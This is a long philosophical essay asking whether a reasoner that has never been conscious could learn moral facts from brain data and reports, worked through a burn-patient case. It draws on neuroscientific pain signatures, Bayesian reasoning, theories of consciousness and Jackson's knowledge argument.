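# Can moral knowledge be derived from physical facts by a mind that has never been conscious?

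## The argument and the terms it uses

Moral epistemology is the part of philosophy that asks how anyone comes to know what is good, bad, right or wrong. One of its open questions is whether a mind that has never had an experience could have such knowledge. The question comes up mostly in writing about superintelligence, an intellect far smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, because such a machine might reason superbly and feel nothing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of the word leaves that possibility open. Vinding quotes and disputes the definition in *Consciousness*. Some writers think an unfeeling machine could still work out what is good and bad by learning from physical evidence which brain states go with which experiences, and reasoning from there to value. Others think a mind without experiences could not even begin to do this.

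Suppose a burn patient lies awake in intensive care with a breathing tube in his throat, unable to speak, write or nod. A scanner records his brain activity and passes the data to an unconscious reasoner, a system that reasons at or above human level and has no experiences. The system also has scans of thousands of earlier burn patients, along with records of what they did and what they said once they could talk. The staff want to know whether this man is in agony and whether they ought to raise his dose of painkiller. A nurse who once scalded her own arm has an opinion. According to the argument, the system can also produce a judgment on these questions, and the staff should take it seriously.

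### Four premises and a conclusion

1. What is good or bad depends at least partly on conscious states, that is, on what creatures experience.
2. Conscious states vary lawfully with physical states: the same kind of brain activity goes with the same kind of experience.
3. A reasoner can learn those laws from outside, from brain data, behaviour and reports.
4. Facts about conscious states settle value claims once the reasoner adds a bridge premise, meaning a premise that links a descriptive fact to a value claim, such as "agony is bad". A reasoner can learn the bridge premise without experience too.

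Therefore an unconscious reasoner can derive value claims from physical facts. What it lacks is certainty, not competence.

On the ward, the system starts from a scan that shows a certain pattern in the man's brain. Earlier patients with that pattern reported agony, and patients who reported relief showed a different one, so the system concludes that he is probably in agony. It adds the premise that agony is bad and concludes that something bad is happening to him. To answer the question about the dose, it needs two more premises. One is the medical premise that the drug will relieve him without doing worse damage. The other is that one ought to relieve what is bad when no weightier consideration counts against it. This is a second bridge premise, from "bad" to "ought", and it is easy to leave out when stating the argument briefly.

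The numbered version is a reconstruction, since the argument seems to have no canonical text and its parts come from authors who were mostly writing about other things. The closest to a single source is *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong by JonatasMueller. The essay attacks Bostrom's thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, and it rests all ethical value on good and bad feelings. In the comments, the author concedes that people could build machines with no such feelings. These machines would have to infer that feelings exist by observing living organisms and their culture, and would be only as sure of this as of the rest of their picture of the world. If they didn't infer it, they might decide that there are no moral facts. The author makes these claims in a few lines and doesn't defend them.

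*How to discover the nature of sentience, and ethics* proposes to map the exact physical conditions for an experience, such as tasting something sweet, and then to treat what should be done as a function of sentience alone. *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology* describes a research programme that looks for the true morality in the physical and cognitive causes of human choices, and then idealises the decision procedure it finds there. The programme doesn't obviously require the researcher to have feelings, so it might be a way for a reasoner to learn a bridge premise without having them. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, observes that an agent who knows that pain matters, and knows its neural correlates, can identify pain without feeling anything.

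Semler accepts something close to the conclusion, as a claim about what a moral agent needs, and JonatasMueller tentatively accepts it. Vinding rejects it and cites the philosopher David Pearce in support. Carissa Véliz, one of several philosophers Semler answers, also rejects it.

### What the first three premises commit one to

Premise 1 is a weaker claim than it may look. The words "at least partly" leave room for promises, equality or knowledge to matter in their own right, and the premise leaves open whether every conscious being counts. Many philosophers go further and tie moral standing closely to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, as the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* notes. Bostrom illustrates the intuition with a technologically advanced society that contains no conscious beings. *Principia Qualia*, a proposal for research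 on consciousness, quotes his description of it as a place of "economic miracles and technological awesomeness, with nobody there to benefit".

*Morality without Consciousness* rejects even the weak version. It argues that no experience is good or bad in itself, and that ethics should be concerned with preferences, which a creature can show through its behavior. The essay's example is an alien goo that climbs to the highest point of any room and vibrates when something holds it back. It argues that people ought to let the goo climb, whether or not it feels anything. This objection barely weakens the conclusion. If what matters is the burn patient's preference to be out of his present state, the system has less to find out, because it can look for that preference directly without considering the experience.

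A related dispute is whether a being without consciousness could have welfare at all. Veit's *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* reports that Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini ask why a being would have to be conscious to have wellbeing, if its wellbeing can rise and fall with no change in its experience. Veit thinks it would have to be. The answer doesn't affect the case of the man on the ward, since everyone would agree that he is conscious.

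Premise 2 requires regular connections between physical states and experiences, which philosophers call psychophysical laws. For example, "this pattern of brain activity goes with burning pain" would be a psychophysical law if it held without exception. The premise does not require the pain to be identical to the brain activity. *Morality without Consciousness* cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which about 52% of the philosophers who responded accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, the view that minds are wholly physical, and about 32% favoured non-physicalism. A non-physicalist can accept premise 2 by treating psychophysical laws as further laws of nature, on a par with the laws of electromagnetism, while a physicalist can accept it without adding such laws.

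Premise 3 depends heavily on what counts as a physical fact. Facts about neurons count, and so do facts about the man's burned skin, his pulse and his facial expressions before he was intubated. Facts about speech and writing count too. When an earlier patient told her doctor that the change of dressings was the worst pain of her life, her mouth produced sounds and the doctor's pen left ink on a chart. These are physical events, so a reasoner can ask what caused them. It can do the same with memoirs, court testimony and all of moral philosophy. The patient's report may be false, but it is a fact that she made it, and her agony is a hypothesis that would explain why.

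Including reports makes the argument easier to defend, but it also claims less than a phrase like "morality from physics" suggests. JonatasMueller distinguishes two machines. One infers feelings from organisms and their culture, and the other deduces them from scratch, which he doubts is possible. Premise 3 needs only the first. *Morality without Consciousness* is more hopeful about deducing feelings from scratch. It replies to an earlier essay, which claimed that a civilisation of unconscious robots would never suspect that consciousness exists, and calls that conclusion premature as long as consciousness may be part of physical reality. The system on the ward does not have to discover consciousness unaided, because although it has never been conscious, it can read an enormous quantity of notes by people who were.

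### Two gaps

The argument has to cross two gaps, which are easy to confuse because people usually cross both at once. The first is between physical facts and experience. A reasoner who has a scan of a man must work out what, if anything, he feels, and premises 2 and 3 are supposed to make that possible. The second is between experience and value. Even if the reasoner knows that the man is in agony, it must still work out why that is bad and why anyone should do something about it. The argument relies on premise 4 for this step, and the difficulty is a case of what philosophers call the is-ought gap, after David Hume.

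A mind can get across either gap and fail at the other, as the people around the bed might show.

| | Gets from experience to value | Does not get from experience to value |
|---|---|---|
| **Gets from physical facts to experience** | The nurse, who sees that the man is in agony and judges that this is bad | A pain scientist who reads agony off the scan and has no idea whether agony counts against anything |
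| **Does not get from physical facts to experience** | A visitor who knows that agony is bad and takes the motionless man to be comfortable | An infant looking at the scan on the screen |

Semler describes someone much like the visitor, who knows that inflicting pain is a moral reason against an act but misses the pain because they have trouble reading faces. More neuroscience would help this person but not the pain scientist, who already has all of it. The argument puts the unconscious reasoner in the nurse's cell, so evidence that it is good at reading scans is only half of what a defender needs.

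The argument also assumes that there are moral facts to be right about. The view that suits it best is naturalistic moral realism, on which moral facts are natural facts, independent of anyone's opinion and open to empirical study. On that view, "this man's state is bad" is the same sort of claim as "this man's kidneys are failing", and we can hope to establish it in a similar way.

### The terms

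In this argument, "conscious" always means phenomenally conscious. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. The burn patient's pain is conscious in this sense because it hurts. A state is access conscious if its content is available to other mental systems, such as memory and reasoning. The unconscious reasoner has no experiences, but it has many access conscious states. For example, it can use the information that the man's left arm is burned when it plans his treatment.

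Evidence from humans hints that access and experience can occur separately. Reducing Suffering's *Consciousness is a process not a moment* mentions blindsight, a condition in which people steer around obstacles without reporting any awareness of seeing them. The example is imperfect because people with blindsight cannot reason freely from what their eyes detect, so they lack access as well as the reported experience.

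Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience. A warm bath and a scald both cause sensations of heat, but with opposite valence. Pains and pleasures are the standard examples, and the Global Priorities Institute adds nausea and experiences of the sublime. Some experiences may have no valence, such as Semler's example of seeing a square. The argument relies almost entirely on experiences that have valence.

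A philosophical zombie is an imagined being that is physically or functionally just like a human but has no experiences. The burn patient's zombie twin would have the same burns and the same scan, and he would complain just as bitterly after the tube came out, though he had never felt pain. If such a twin is even conceivable, no one can deduce the pain from the scan by logic alone, and the reasoner also needs psychophysical laws.

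Unlike a zombie, which would claim to feel pain, the unconscious reasoner can truthfully say that it has never felt anything, and it need not resemble a human in its parts or behaviour. A philosopher who finds zombies incoherent can therefore still accept that an unconscious reasoner is possible. The system's lack of experiences is an assumption of the argument, not a prediction about computers. *It probably doesn't matter whether software can be made sentient* cites a survey in which around 40% of philosophers expected future AI systems to be conscious, and lists others who think that conventional hardware never could be. If the 40% are right, the argument does not apply to those systems.

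Two terms name what the nurse has and the system lacks. Acquaintance is direct awareness of one's own experience, such as the nurse's awareness of the pain of her scald while it lasted. A phenomenal concept is a concept of an experience that one gets by having the experience. The nurse got one from her scald and has used it to think about burns ever since.

The conclusion also depends on four other terms. Knowledge, in the everyday sense, allows a little doubt. The hospital pharmacist knows that morphine relieves pain, even though the trials could conceivably be wrong. Certainty allows no doubt, and some say that acquaintance with one's own pain provides it, so the patient cannot be wrong that he hurts. Competence means reliably reaching correct moral judgements, including in new cases, such as a patient with a nerve injury that appears nowhere in the system's records. Moral understanding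 is grasping why something is right or wrong. A system with moral understanding could explain that withholding morphine is wrong because of what the patient is going through, while a system without it could only cite the ward's rules.

JonatasMueller illustrates the difference between knowledge and certainty with made-up numbers, giving 100% to one's own feelings and 95% to physical theories and the feelings of others. Suppose the system gives 95% to the claim that the man is in agony and 95% to the claim that agony is bad, and that the two are independent. It should then give about 90% (0.95 × 0.95) to both being true, and doctors act on less certainty than that. The nurse doesn't reach 100% either, because she is certain at most of the pain of her own scald and has to infer the patient's pain from the outside, much as the system does. If acquaintance gives her an advantage in certainty,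 most of it concerns the bridge premise that agony is bad, because she has felt at least one of the things that premise is about and the system has only read about them.

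## From brain states to experience: what can be learned from outside

The first gap is between the burn patient's scan and what he feels. Under premise 2, psychophysical laws connect the two, and under premise 3, a reasoner can learn those laws from outside. Pain researchers already have a way to find rough versions of such laws. They record people's brain activity while something hurts them, ask how much it hurt, and fit a statistical model that predicts the answers from the recordings. They then test the model on new people, and if it predicts well, they can apply it to someone who can't answer. No step requires the researcher to have felt pain, and computers already do most of the fitting.

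### The neurologic pain signature

In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013) carried out this procedure up to and including the test on new people. They scanned 114 healthy volunteers in four studies, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood. In each study, a device heated the volunteers' left forearms.

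Twenty people took part in the first study. The researchers chose four temperatures for each person, from a harmless warmth (41°C on average) to a heat that the person rated 7 on a nine-point scale (47°C on average), and applied each temperature 12 times. A regression algorithm then gave a weight to every small cube of tissue in the brain regions that earlier research had linked to pain. This map of weights is the neurologic pain signature. To apply it to a new scan, researchers multiply the activity in each cube by its weight and add up the results, with a higher total predicting more pain.

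To keep the test fair, the researchers predicted each volunteer's ratings with a model fitted to the other 19. The predictions were off by about one point on average. They also looked for a cut-off that would separate painful cases from painless ones. At least 94% of painful cases landed above the cut-off (sensitivity) and at least 94% of painless cases landed below it (specificity), whether the painless case was warmth, waiting for the heat or remembering it.

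The same signature did about as well (93% on both measures) with 33 new people in a different scanner, although the researchers had to reset the cut-off. It also predicted ratings after they accounted for temperature, so it carried information about the pain and not only about the heat. In the third study, a harder test, 40 volunteers who still felt rejected after a recent breakup looked at photographs of their former partners in the scanner. The signature distinguished painful heat from rejection with 85% sensitivity but only 73% specificity. In the last study, 21 volunteers received remifentanil, an opioid painkiller. The signature's response fell by 53% at the peak concentration, and it fell just as far when the volunteers believed they were getting no drug.

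Wager and colleagues had tested the signature with brief heat on healthy people, and they didn't claim it was ready for patients. They pointed out that such a signature could not rule out pain with an unusual basis in the brain, so a low reading on the ward would not prove that the man is comfortable.

Later results are mixed. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* analyses experiments in which the signature picked out the painful or uncomfortable condition for 87% to 100% of participants when the stimulus was in the stomach, rectum or gullet. According to *The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo*, it also responds to an anti-inflammatory drug, compared with a placebo, in people with arthritic knees. But in *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature*, the signature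 rose in 40 volunteers when they were short of breath, and rose even more when they touched their fingers to their thumbs, which doesn't hurt.

Chronic pain seems harder to detect from brain activity. *Biological markers and psychosocial factors predict chronic pain conditions* tested fibromyalgia and similar conditions with a different kind of brain measure, based on how activity in separate regions rises and falls together. The measure scored 0.64 to 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Many models are never tested on new patients. *Generalisation of EEG-Based Pain Biomarker Classification for Predicting Central Neuropathic Pain* cites a survey of more than 500 neuroimaging studies, of which only 9% tested their models on new datasets. *Functional magnetic resonance imaging in neuropathic pain*, a 2026 review, leaves open whether such findings will become useful in the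 clinic.

For the burn patient, the most important correction concerns differences between people. Han, Ashar and colleagues (2021), in *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature*, found that the signature closely tracks changes in one person's pain but correlates only modestly with differences between people's reports. Tiemann, Bott and colleagues (2026), in *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals*, found a sharper contrast using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. They gave 161 people in Munich brief laser pulses on the hand, in two sessions about a month apart, and studied the differences in pain that the strength of the pulse did not explain. A model of why one person's pain varied from pulse to pulse also worked on 111 people in Beijing, though it explained only about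 13% of the variation there. A model of why some people reported more pain than others worked again in the second Munich session but explained none of the differences between people in Beijing.

EEG may be partly to blame, since it picks up little from deep in the brain. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, used fMRI data from 1,046 people and did find links between brain responses and individual pain sensitivity that held up across datasets. Even so, the system on the ward has no reports from this man, so it must compare him with other people to judge how much pain he is in. It can judge with more confidence whether he is in more pain than he was before the nurses changed his dressings.

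### From a reading to a probability

Suppose the man is already on a heavy dose of painkiller, and one in ten patients on that dose is still in agony. Before the scan, the system therefore assigns a 10% probability to his being in agony. Suppose also that the signature detects agony with 94% sensitivity and specificity. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how well the signature detects agony in intensive care.

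Out of 1,000 such patients, 100 are in agony, and 94 of them get a positive reading. The other 900 are not in agony, but 6% of them, or 54 people, get a positive reading as well. That makes 148 positive readings, 94 of them correct, so a positive reading means a 64% chance of agony:

P(agony | positive) = (0.94 × 0.10) / (0.94 × 0.10 + 0.06 × 0.90) ≈ 0.64

The probability is well below 94% because patients who are not in agony are much more common. It also depends heavily on specificity. If the system uses the signature's figures for separating pain from heartbreak (85% sensitivity and 73% specificity), the same positive reading raises the probability of agony from 10% to only 26%.

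Further evidence can raise the system's probability that the man is in agony. A positive reading is about 16 times as likely if he is in agony as if he isn't (0.94/0.06), which turns odds of 1 to 9 into about 1.7 to 1. Suppose his pulse jumps when the nurses touch his burned arm, and that this is three times as likely if he is in agony. The odds become 5.2 to 1, or 84%. Suppose the reading then drops after a test dose of remifentanil, and that this is four times as likely if he was in agony. The odds become about 21 to 1, or 95%.

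Multiplying like this is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given whether he is in agony. A second scan an hour later wouldn't qualify, because any oddity of his brain that raised the first reading would probably raise the second. Pulse is only a little better, since a reflex response to injury could affect both his pulse and the signature. A grimace may add more, because it may carry information that the signature misses. In *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain*, earlier signatures failed to predict how volunteers' faces moved when heat hurt them.

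### Reports as the yardstick

All of these probabilities derive from people's reports. Wager and colleagues fitted their model to people's pain ratings and judged its predictions by whether they matched such ratings. Suppose stoical burn patients habitually say 4 when their pain deserves a 7. A model trained on their ratings will predict 4 from their brain activity and pass every test, because the patients in the test group understate their pain too. More data of the same kind would make the model more precise without correcting the error.

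Researchers can catch some errors from outside. The hidden infusions of remifentanil make it hard to believe that the signature merely follows what people think they ought to say. But it is less clear what to do when a report and a scan disagree. *Why Learning Requires Feeling* (Berg, 2026) describes an experiment by Bingel and colleagues in which people received the same heat and the same concentration of remifentanil throughout. Expecting relief doubled the drug's benefit, and expecting the opposite eliminated it. If a patient reports relief because he expects it, but his signature stays high, he may be wrong about his own pain, or the signature may miss part of it. Woo, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception*, looked for a second signature to account for the part of people's ratings that neither the stimulus nor the first signature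 explained. They treated the ratings as the authority, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from the scans.

The nurse can check the scanner's reading in a way that the system can't. She could lie in the scanner, let someone heat her arm, and see whether the reading rises when her arm hurts. She would be comparing the reading with the pain itself, while the system can only compare it with reports.

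This one case adds little to the calibration. Including her among thousands of volunteers would hardly change the weights, and she would learn nothing about a stoical patient, because she still couldn't compare his pain with his words. To use her own pain as data, she would also have to remember how bad it was and give it a number, which would be a report like everyone else's. Her case is much more useful for asking whether the reports are about experiences at all, a question the pain researchers never had to raise.

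### Experience, or only a cause of talk about it

A complete explanation of why burn patients talk about agony might mention only physical causes, from damaged skin through nerves and brain to the muscles of the mouth. It would also have to explain why a few patients insist that no description of nerves could capture what the pain is like. The philosopher David Chalmers calls the task of explaining such claims the meta-problem of consciousness. An unconscious reasoner could solve the meta-problem, decide that it had found a cause of talk about experience, and still need a reason to believe that experience exists.

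Bayesian reasoning alone won't supply one. The earlier patients felt agony on one hypothesis, and on another they were philosophical zombies with exactly the same brains. Both hypotheses predict every word on the charts, so the system should finish with the odds it started with, however many charts it reads. Unlike the system, the nurse has a starting point, because she can rule out the zombie hypothesis for her own brain, and it would be very odd if hers were the only conscious human brain.

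Whether this defeats premise 3 depends on how experience is related to the brain. If materialism is true, agony is some physical or functional process, and zombies are impossible even if we can imagine them. The process that causes the patients' reports then either is the agony or is closely connected with it, so the system has found what it was looking for, though it describes it in physical or functional terms. The next section covers whether the system would still be missing something, like Mary, the scientist who knows all about colour vision but has never seen colour. If experiences are non-physical but affect neurons, the physical explanation will have gaps that the system could in principle find.

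Premise 3 is hardest to defend if experience is non-physical and has no effects. The physical record would then give the system no reason to add agony to its theory. The nurse would be better placed, although on this view her pain would not cause even her talk about pain.

The system might also conclude that nobody feels anything. Strong illusionism, as Birch (2022) uses the term, is the view that phenomenal consciousness does not exist. An illusionist can explain talk about experience by supposing that brains misdescribe their own workings. Most people find this unbelievable because their own pain seems to refute it, but the system has never felt pain, so it could reasonably accept the theory. Premise 1 would then be no use to it, because it would believe there are no conscious states for good and bad to depend on.

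I don't think the system has to go that far.

A mind that has never been conscious can know that nearly all humans who consider the question say that experience is real, including many who know the neuroscience. Zombies would say so too, so this testimony can't settle whether experience is real. But if the mind takes materialism seriously, and has not refuted the views on which experience has effects, it should assign a substantial probability that the patients felt what they said they felt. It can then weigh their probable agony much as doctors weigh a probable infection.

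### Inverted valence

Suppose a burn gives a man the feeling that other people get from a warm bath, but he still screams, pulls his arm away and rates his pain at 9. If his brain differs from other people's, the system may detect the difference, but his normal reports won't show what it means. If his brain is just like theirs, he is a counterexample to premise 2, so accepting that premise means assuming that no such people exist.

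In the more troubling version, everyone's experiences are inverted. The psychophysical laws are still perfectly regular, but they pair brain states with the opposite experiences, so what people call agony feels delightful. Premise 2 holds and the model passes every test, yet the system mistakes every pleasant experience for an unpleasant one, and vice versa. The nurse would know from her scald which way the laws run, at least in her own case.

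The idea of inverted valence probably doesn't make sense. Inverted colours are fairly easy to imagine, because someone who saw red where others see green could still stop at traffic lights. Inverted valence requires a man who enjoys a feeling while he begs for morphine, and whose enjoyment never affects what he does. If wanting a feeling to stop is part of what makes it unpleasant, nobody could have such a feeling, and behaviour is a good guide to valence.

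Still, behaviour and feeling can diverge to some extent. Berg cites work by Berridge and Robinson in which animals without enough dopamine stopped pursuing rewards, yet still reacted with apparent pleasure when they got them. Birch mentions evidence that larger sums of money motivate people more strongly even when the amounts are shown too briefly to notice. A reasoner that inferred valence only from approach and avoidance would make mistakes in such cases, but it could learn to correct them, since scientists discovered both effects by experiment and not by consulting their own feelings.

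### Animals, and questions that may have no answer

Newborns can't report pain, and *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* describes an attempt to infer it from their brain scans using signatures fitted to adults. This is questionable because memory, fear and anticipation shape adult pain and may not shape a newborn's. The signatures can at least be applied to newborns, who have human brains, but not to octopuses, which have no thalamus or cortex.

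Researchers start from behaviour. Birch describes a 2021 study in which Crook injected octopuses with acetic acid. The animals groomed the injured spot until a local anaesthetic took effect. They also came to avoid the chamber where they were injured and to prefer the one where they received the anaesthetic. Animal welfare scientists widely accept this sort of evidence for pain. A sceptic can reply that an octopus may represent an injury as bad without feeling anything.

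Birch argues that this dispute may have no correct answer under type-B materialism, a popular version of materialism on which experiences are physical but can't be deduced from a physical description. Let F be the functional property that accompanies consciousness in humans, such as making information available across the whole brain, and let N be the neural machinery that does this in mammals. People form the concept of consciousness by attending to their own experiences and thinking, roughly, "that sort of thing". F and N are both present whenever they do this, so nothing about the concept determines whether it refers to F or to N. An octopus may well have F without N. Birch follows the philosopher David Papineau in concluding that there would be no fact about whether an animal with F but not N is conscious. Ned Block instead assumes there is a fact that we can't know.

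Peter Carruthers, another materialist, compares the concept to someone's habit of calling certain places "that sort of neighbourhood". In the speaker's own country, these places are prosperous and free of guns. In another country, the two features don't always occur together, but we could still take the speaker there and ask which places are that sort of neighbourhood. Nobody can access an octopus's mental states from the inside and report whether the concept applies to them.

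Nicholas Shea has suggested that the concept may refer to whichever property explains the successful predictions people make with it, such as the prediction that they will remember what they consciously saw. Birch replies that F and N explain these successes equally well, F in terms of functions and N in terms of neurons. We could use predictions about octopuses to tell F and N apart, but to count those predictions as successes we would first have to decide that octopuses are conscious.

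The reply seems right, so a type-B materialist probably has to accept the indeterminacy. Dualists don't, because they think consciousness is a special further property for the concept to pick out. The burn patient's case is clear on either view, since he has both F and N. If Birch is right, a system that failed to determine whether the octopus suffers would not be missing anything a conscious observer could know.

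### Machines and theories of consciousness

A language model can describe pain movingly, but it learned to do so from text by humans, and it might write the same description whether or not it felt anything. Its reports are therefore weak evidence about whether it is conscious. To judge a machine, the reasoner needs a theory of which features of the human brain matter for consciousness, so that it can look for those features in the machine.

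In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of two leading theories, whose supporters had agreed on the predictions beforehand. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts work as a unified whole. The consortium showed 256 people clearly visible images, such as faces and letters, and recorded their brain activity by three methods. Integrated information theory predicted that regions at the back of the brain would stay synchronised while an image was in view, but the researchers did not find this sustained synchrony. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity towards the front of the brain when an image disappeared, but this was mostly absent.

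Some of each theory's predictions were also correct. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image, and some information about the image reached the front. The results count against parts of both theories but eliminate neither. They also concern what healthy adults see, so they don't show how either theory would apply to pain, let alone to a machine.

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, doubts that better experiments will settle the question soon. He lists ten features that might be essential to consciousness, among them unity, self-representation and availability for reasoning, and argues that introspection, conceptual analysis and near-term science cannot show which of them are. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. An unconscious reasoner relying on our literature would face the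 same disagreement. It might reason about the evidence better than we do, but humans would still be the only subjects whose reports it had much reason to trust.

Berg's proposal would make the task much simpler. It identifies valence with goal-relative prediction error, a signal that tells a learning system whether things went better or worse than its goals and expectations called for. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the standard version of this signal is:

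δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the system has just received, V(s) is the total reward it expected from its previous situation, V(s′) is what it expects from its new one, and γ is a discount on later rewards. A positive δ means things went better than expected. Berg argues that learning requires the direction of an error as well as its size. Berg adds that this signal and feeling seem to change together in the brain, and that the simplest explanation is that they are the same thing, as heat and molecular motion turned out to be. On this account, a thermostat feels nothing because it compares temperatures without learning.

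If Berg is right, a reasoner could calculate the valence of any learner's state without asking for a report. But Berg's thesis also implies that a system has experiences while it learns. Anything that became intelligent through ordinary training would then have been conscious, so a reasoner that had never been conscious could hardly exist.

But the proposal has serious problems. A learner may need a signal with a direction without feeling that signal, and Birch notes that people usually take reinforcement learning algorithms to represent value unconsciously. The formula also fits badly with one of Berg's own examples, an agent that expects a large penalty and gets it. If the penalty is 10 and nothing follows it, δ = −10 + 0 − (−10) = 0. Yet Berg says that the agent feels bad, because something is thwarting its goal. Similarly, the burn patient on his third day may fully expect his agony,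 but expecting it does not make it less bad. Valence would have to depend on how far things are from the goal, whether or not they are surprising, and δ does not measure that distance.

### Simulating a person

The system could also build a detailed model of the nurse's brain, give it the patient's chart, and observe how the simulated nurse decides whether his state is bad. It could then run experiments that nobody could run on the ward, such as deleting her memory of the scald to see whether her judgement changes.

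A rough model of the nurse would predict what she is likely to write in the notes, much as a colleague could, and there is little reason to think it would feel anything. But if running the right computation is enough to produce experience, a nurse simulated neuron by neuron would have experiences. The system would then be conscious, or at least contain someone who is, and we would learn little from its success about what a mind without experiences can know. If computation is not enough, perhaps because experience requires living tissue, the simulated nurse would behave like the real one without experiencing anything. Her opinion about agony would be one more report, no better as evidence than the real nurse's.

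A defender could say that any experiences would belong to the simulated nurse and not to the system, just as a hospital doesn't feel its nurses' burns. This is plausible if the system only reads her conclusions, but less plausible if it uses her memories and feelings directly in its own thinking, because it is then hard to separate her from the system.

Suppose the system came to feel something by running a copy of the patient's brain. It would still have to assume that the same computation produces the same experience in his brain as in its own hardware, and it could not confirm this psychophysical law from its own case alone. If the assumption were correct, the system would also have created a second person in agony in order to learn about the patient.

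## What someone who has never felt pain does not know

Suppose the system on the ward has the right psychophysical laws and has correctly concluded that the burn patient is in agony. The nurse might still object that it has no idea what agony is. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson published what is now called the knowledge argument, which makes this sort of objection precise. Jackson used an example about colour to argue that the world is not entirely physical, but a version about pain bears directly on whether the system can judge that the man's state is bad.

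### Jackson's argument

Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From a black-and-white television she learns everything physical there is to know about how people see colour, from the wavelengths that reach the eye to the muscle movements that produce the words "the sky is blue". One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something, and he reasoned roughly as follows:

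1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows all the physical facts about human colour vision.
2. When she first sees red, she learns a fact about human colour vision that she did not know before.
3. Therefore, some facts about human colour vision are not physical.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* defines "physical" broadly, to include neurons, the causes and effects of experiences, and even the results of psychological experiments, as long as they are not described in terms of what an experience is like. It cites a survey in which 82% of respondents shared Jackson's intuition that Mary, while still in the room, would not know what it is like to see red. It also mentions a real scientist in a somewhat similar position, Knut Nordby, who specialised in colour vision and could not see colours.

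The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* separates a claim about knowledge, that Mary could not have worked out what red looks like from the physical facts, from a claim about the world, that there must therefore be a further, non-physical fact. If a reasoner can't work out what agony is like from physical facts either, the system on the ward is missing something, even if agony is a wholly physical process.

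The system has one advantage over Mary, because it has read thousands of patients' descriptions of their pain, while her lectures leave out all talk of what experiences are like. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel who was perfect at mathematics and could see every atom. He could work out what ammonia does to the lining of a nose, but he could not know how ammonia smells, "unless someone told him so or he had smelled it for himself". Many people have told the system that burns hurt, but it still lacks whatever nobody could learn by being told.

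### Mary's first burn

In *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, Mørch adapts the Mary story to pain. Mary knows all the physical facts about pain but was born unable to feel bodily pain, a condition called congenital insensitivity to pain. She invents a cure, takes it, and badly burns her hand.

After Mary is burned, she knows what pain is like, and Mørch thinks she also learns why people try to avoid it. Before the burn, she could explain their behaviour by citing regularities, down to the basic laws of physics, which she could not explain. Now she can say that people avoid pain because it feels like this, and it doesn't occur to her to ask why that feeling would put people off. Mørch adds a second character, Maya, who knows much less than Mary and has never heard that people avoid pain. When Maya steps on a nail, she can predict at once that everyone will try to avoid this feeling unless they have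 a reason to put up with it.

All of this is knowledge about what people do, not moral knowledge. Someone who takes heroin for the first time may similarly learn why people seek it without learning that they should. Kahane (2009) claims in *Feeling pain for the very first time* that a person's first pain also gives her new normative knowledge, meaning knowledge of what is good or bad or what there is reason to do. Mørch summarises the idea as learning why pain is bad and why we shouldn't inflict it on others.

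Mary surely believed before the burn that pain was bad. She had presumably read it many times, and she may have worked on painkillers. So if she learns something moral from the burn, it is probably a reason for that belief, or a better sense of how bad pain is, rather than the belief itself.

In Jackson's story, Mary learns what an experience is like and who has it at the same time. A variant by Martine Nida-Rümelin separates the two. Marianna leaves her black-and-white surroundings for a room with coloured objects in it, but she can't tell which colour is which. She now knows what it is like to see blue, but she doesn't know that the sky looks that way to other people. Similarly, suppose doctors stimulate Mary's nerves to give her a series of unlabelled sensations, and one is horrible. She may judge that this sensation is bad, but she doesn't yet know that burn patients have it. To find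 out, she needs the psychophysical laws. The system already has these laws and can use them to identify which patients have the sensation, though it has never felt it.

### What she gains

Jackson argued in 1982 that Mary learns a new fact. If he was right, the burn teaches her a fact about pain that was in none of her textbooks, and this may be the fact that makes pain bad. She could still have known beforehand that pain is bad. A hospital porter can know that a bottle is poisonous without knowing what is in it, because someone who does know has labelled it. Similarly, Mary was right to keep people away from pain, but she didn't know what about the experience made this right.

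Kahane's claim is more threatening, because it makes the badness of pain one of the things the nurse learns by feeling pain. Mørch notes that a physicalist can respond by denying that there are moral facts. David Chalmers once remarked that moral facts do not force themselves on us as experiences do. Kahane replies that the badness of pain does force itself on us, through an experience. If this is right, the system has to take the bridge premise "agony is bad" on trust from people who have felt pain. A related thesis is less threatening. Lee argues in *Metaethical Experientialism* that anyone who knows what extreme pain is like is in a position to know that it is bad. That would give the nurse one way to learn the bridge premise, but it wouldn't rule out others.

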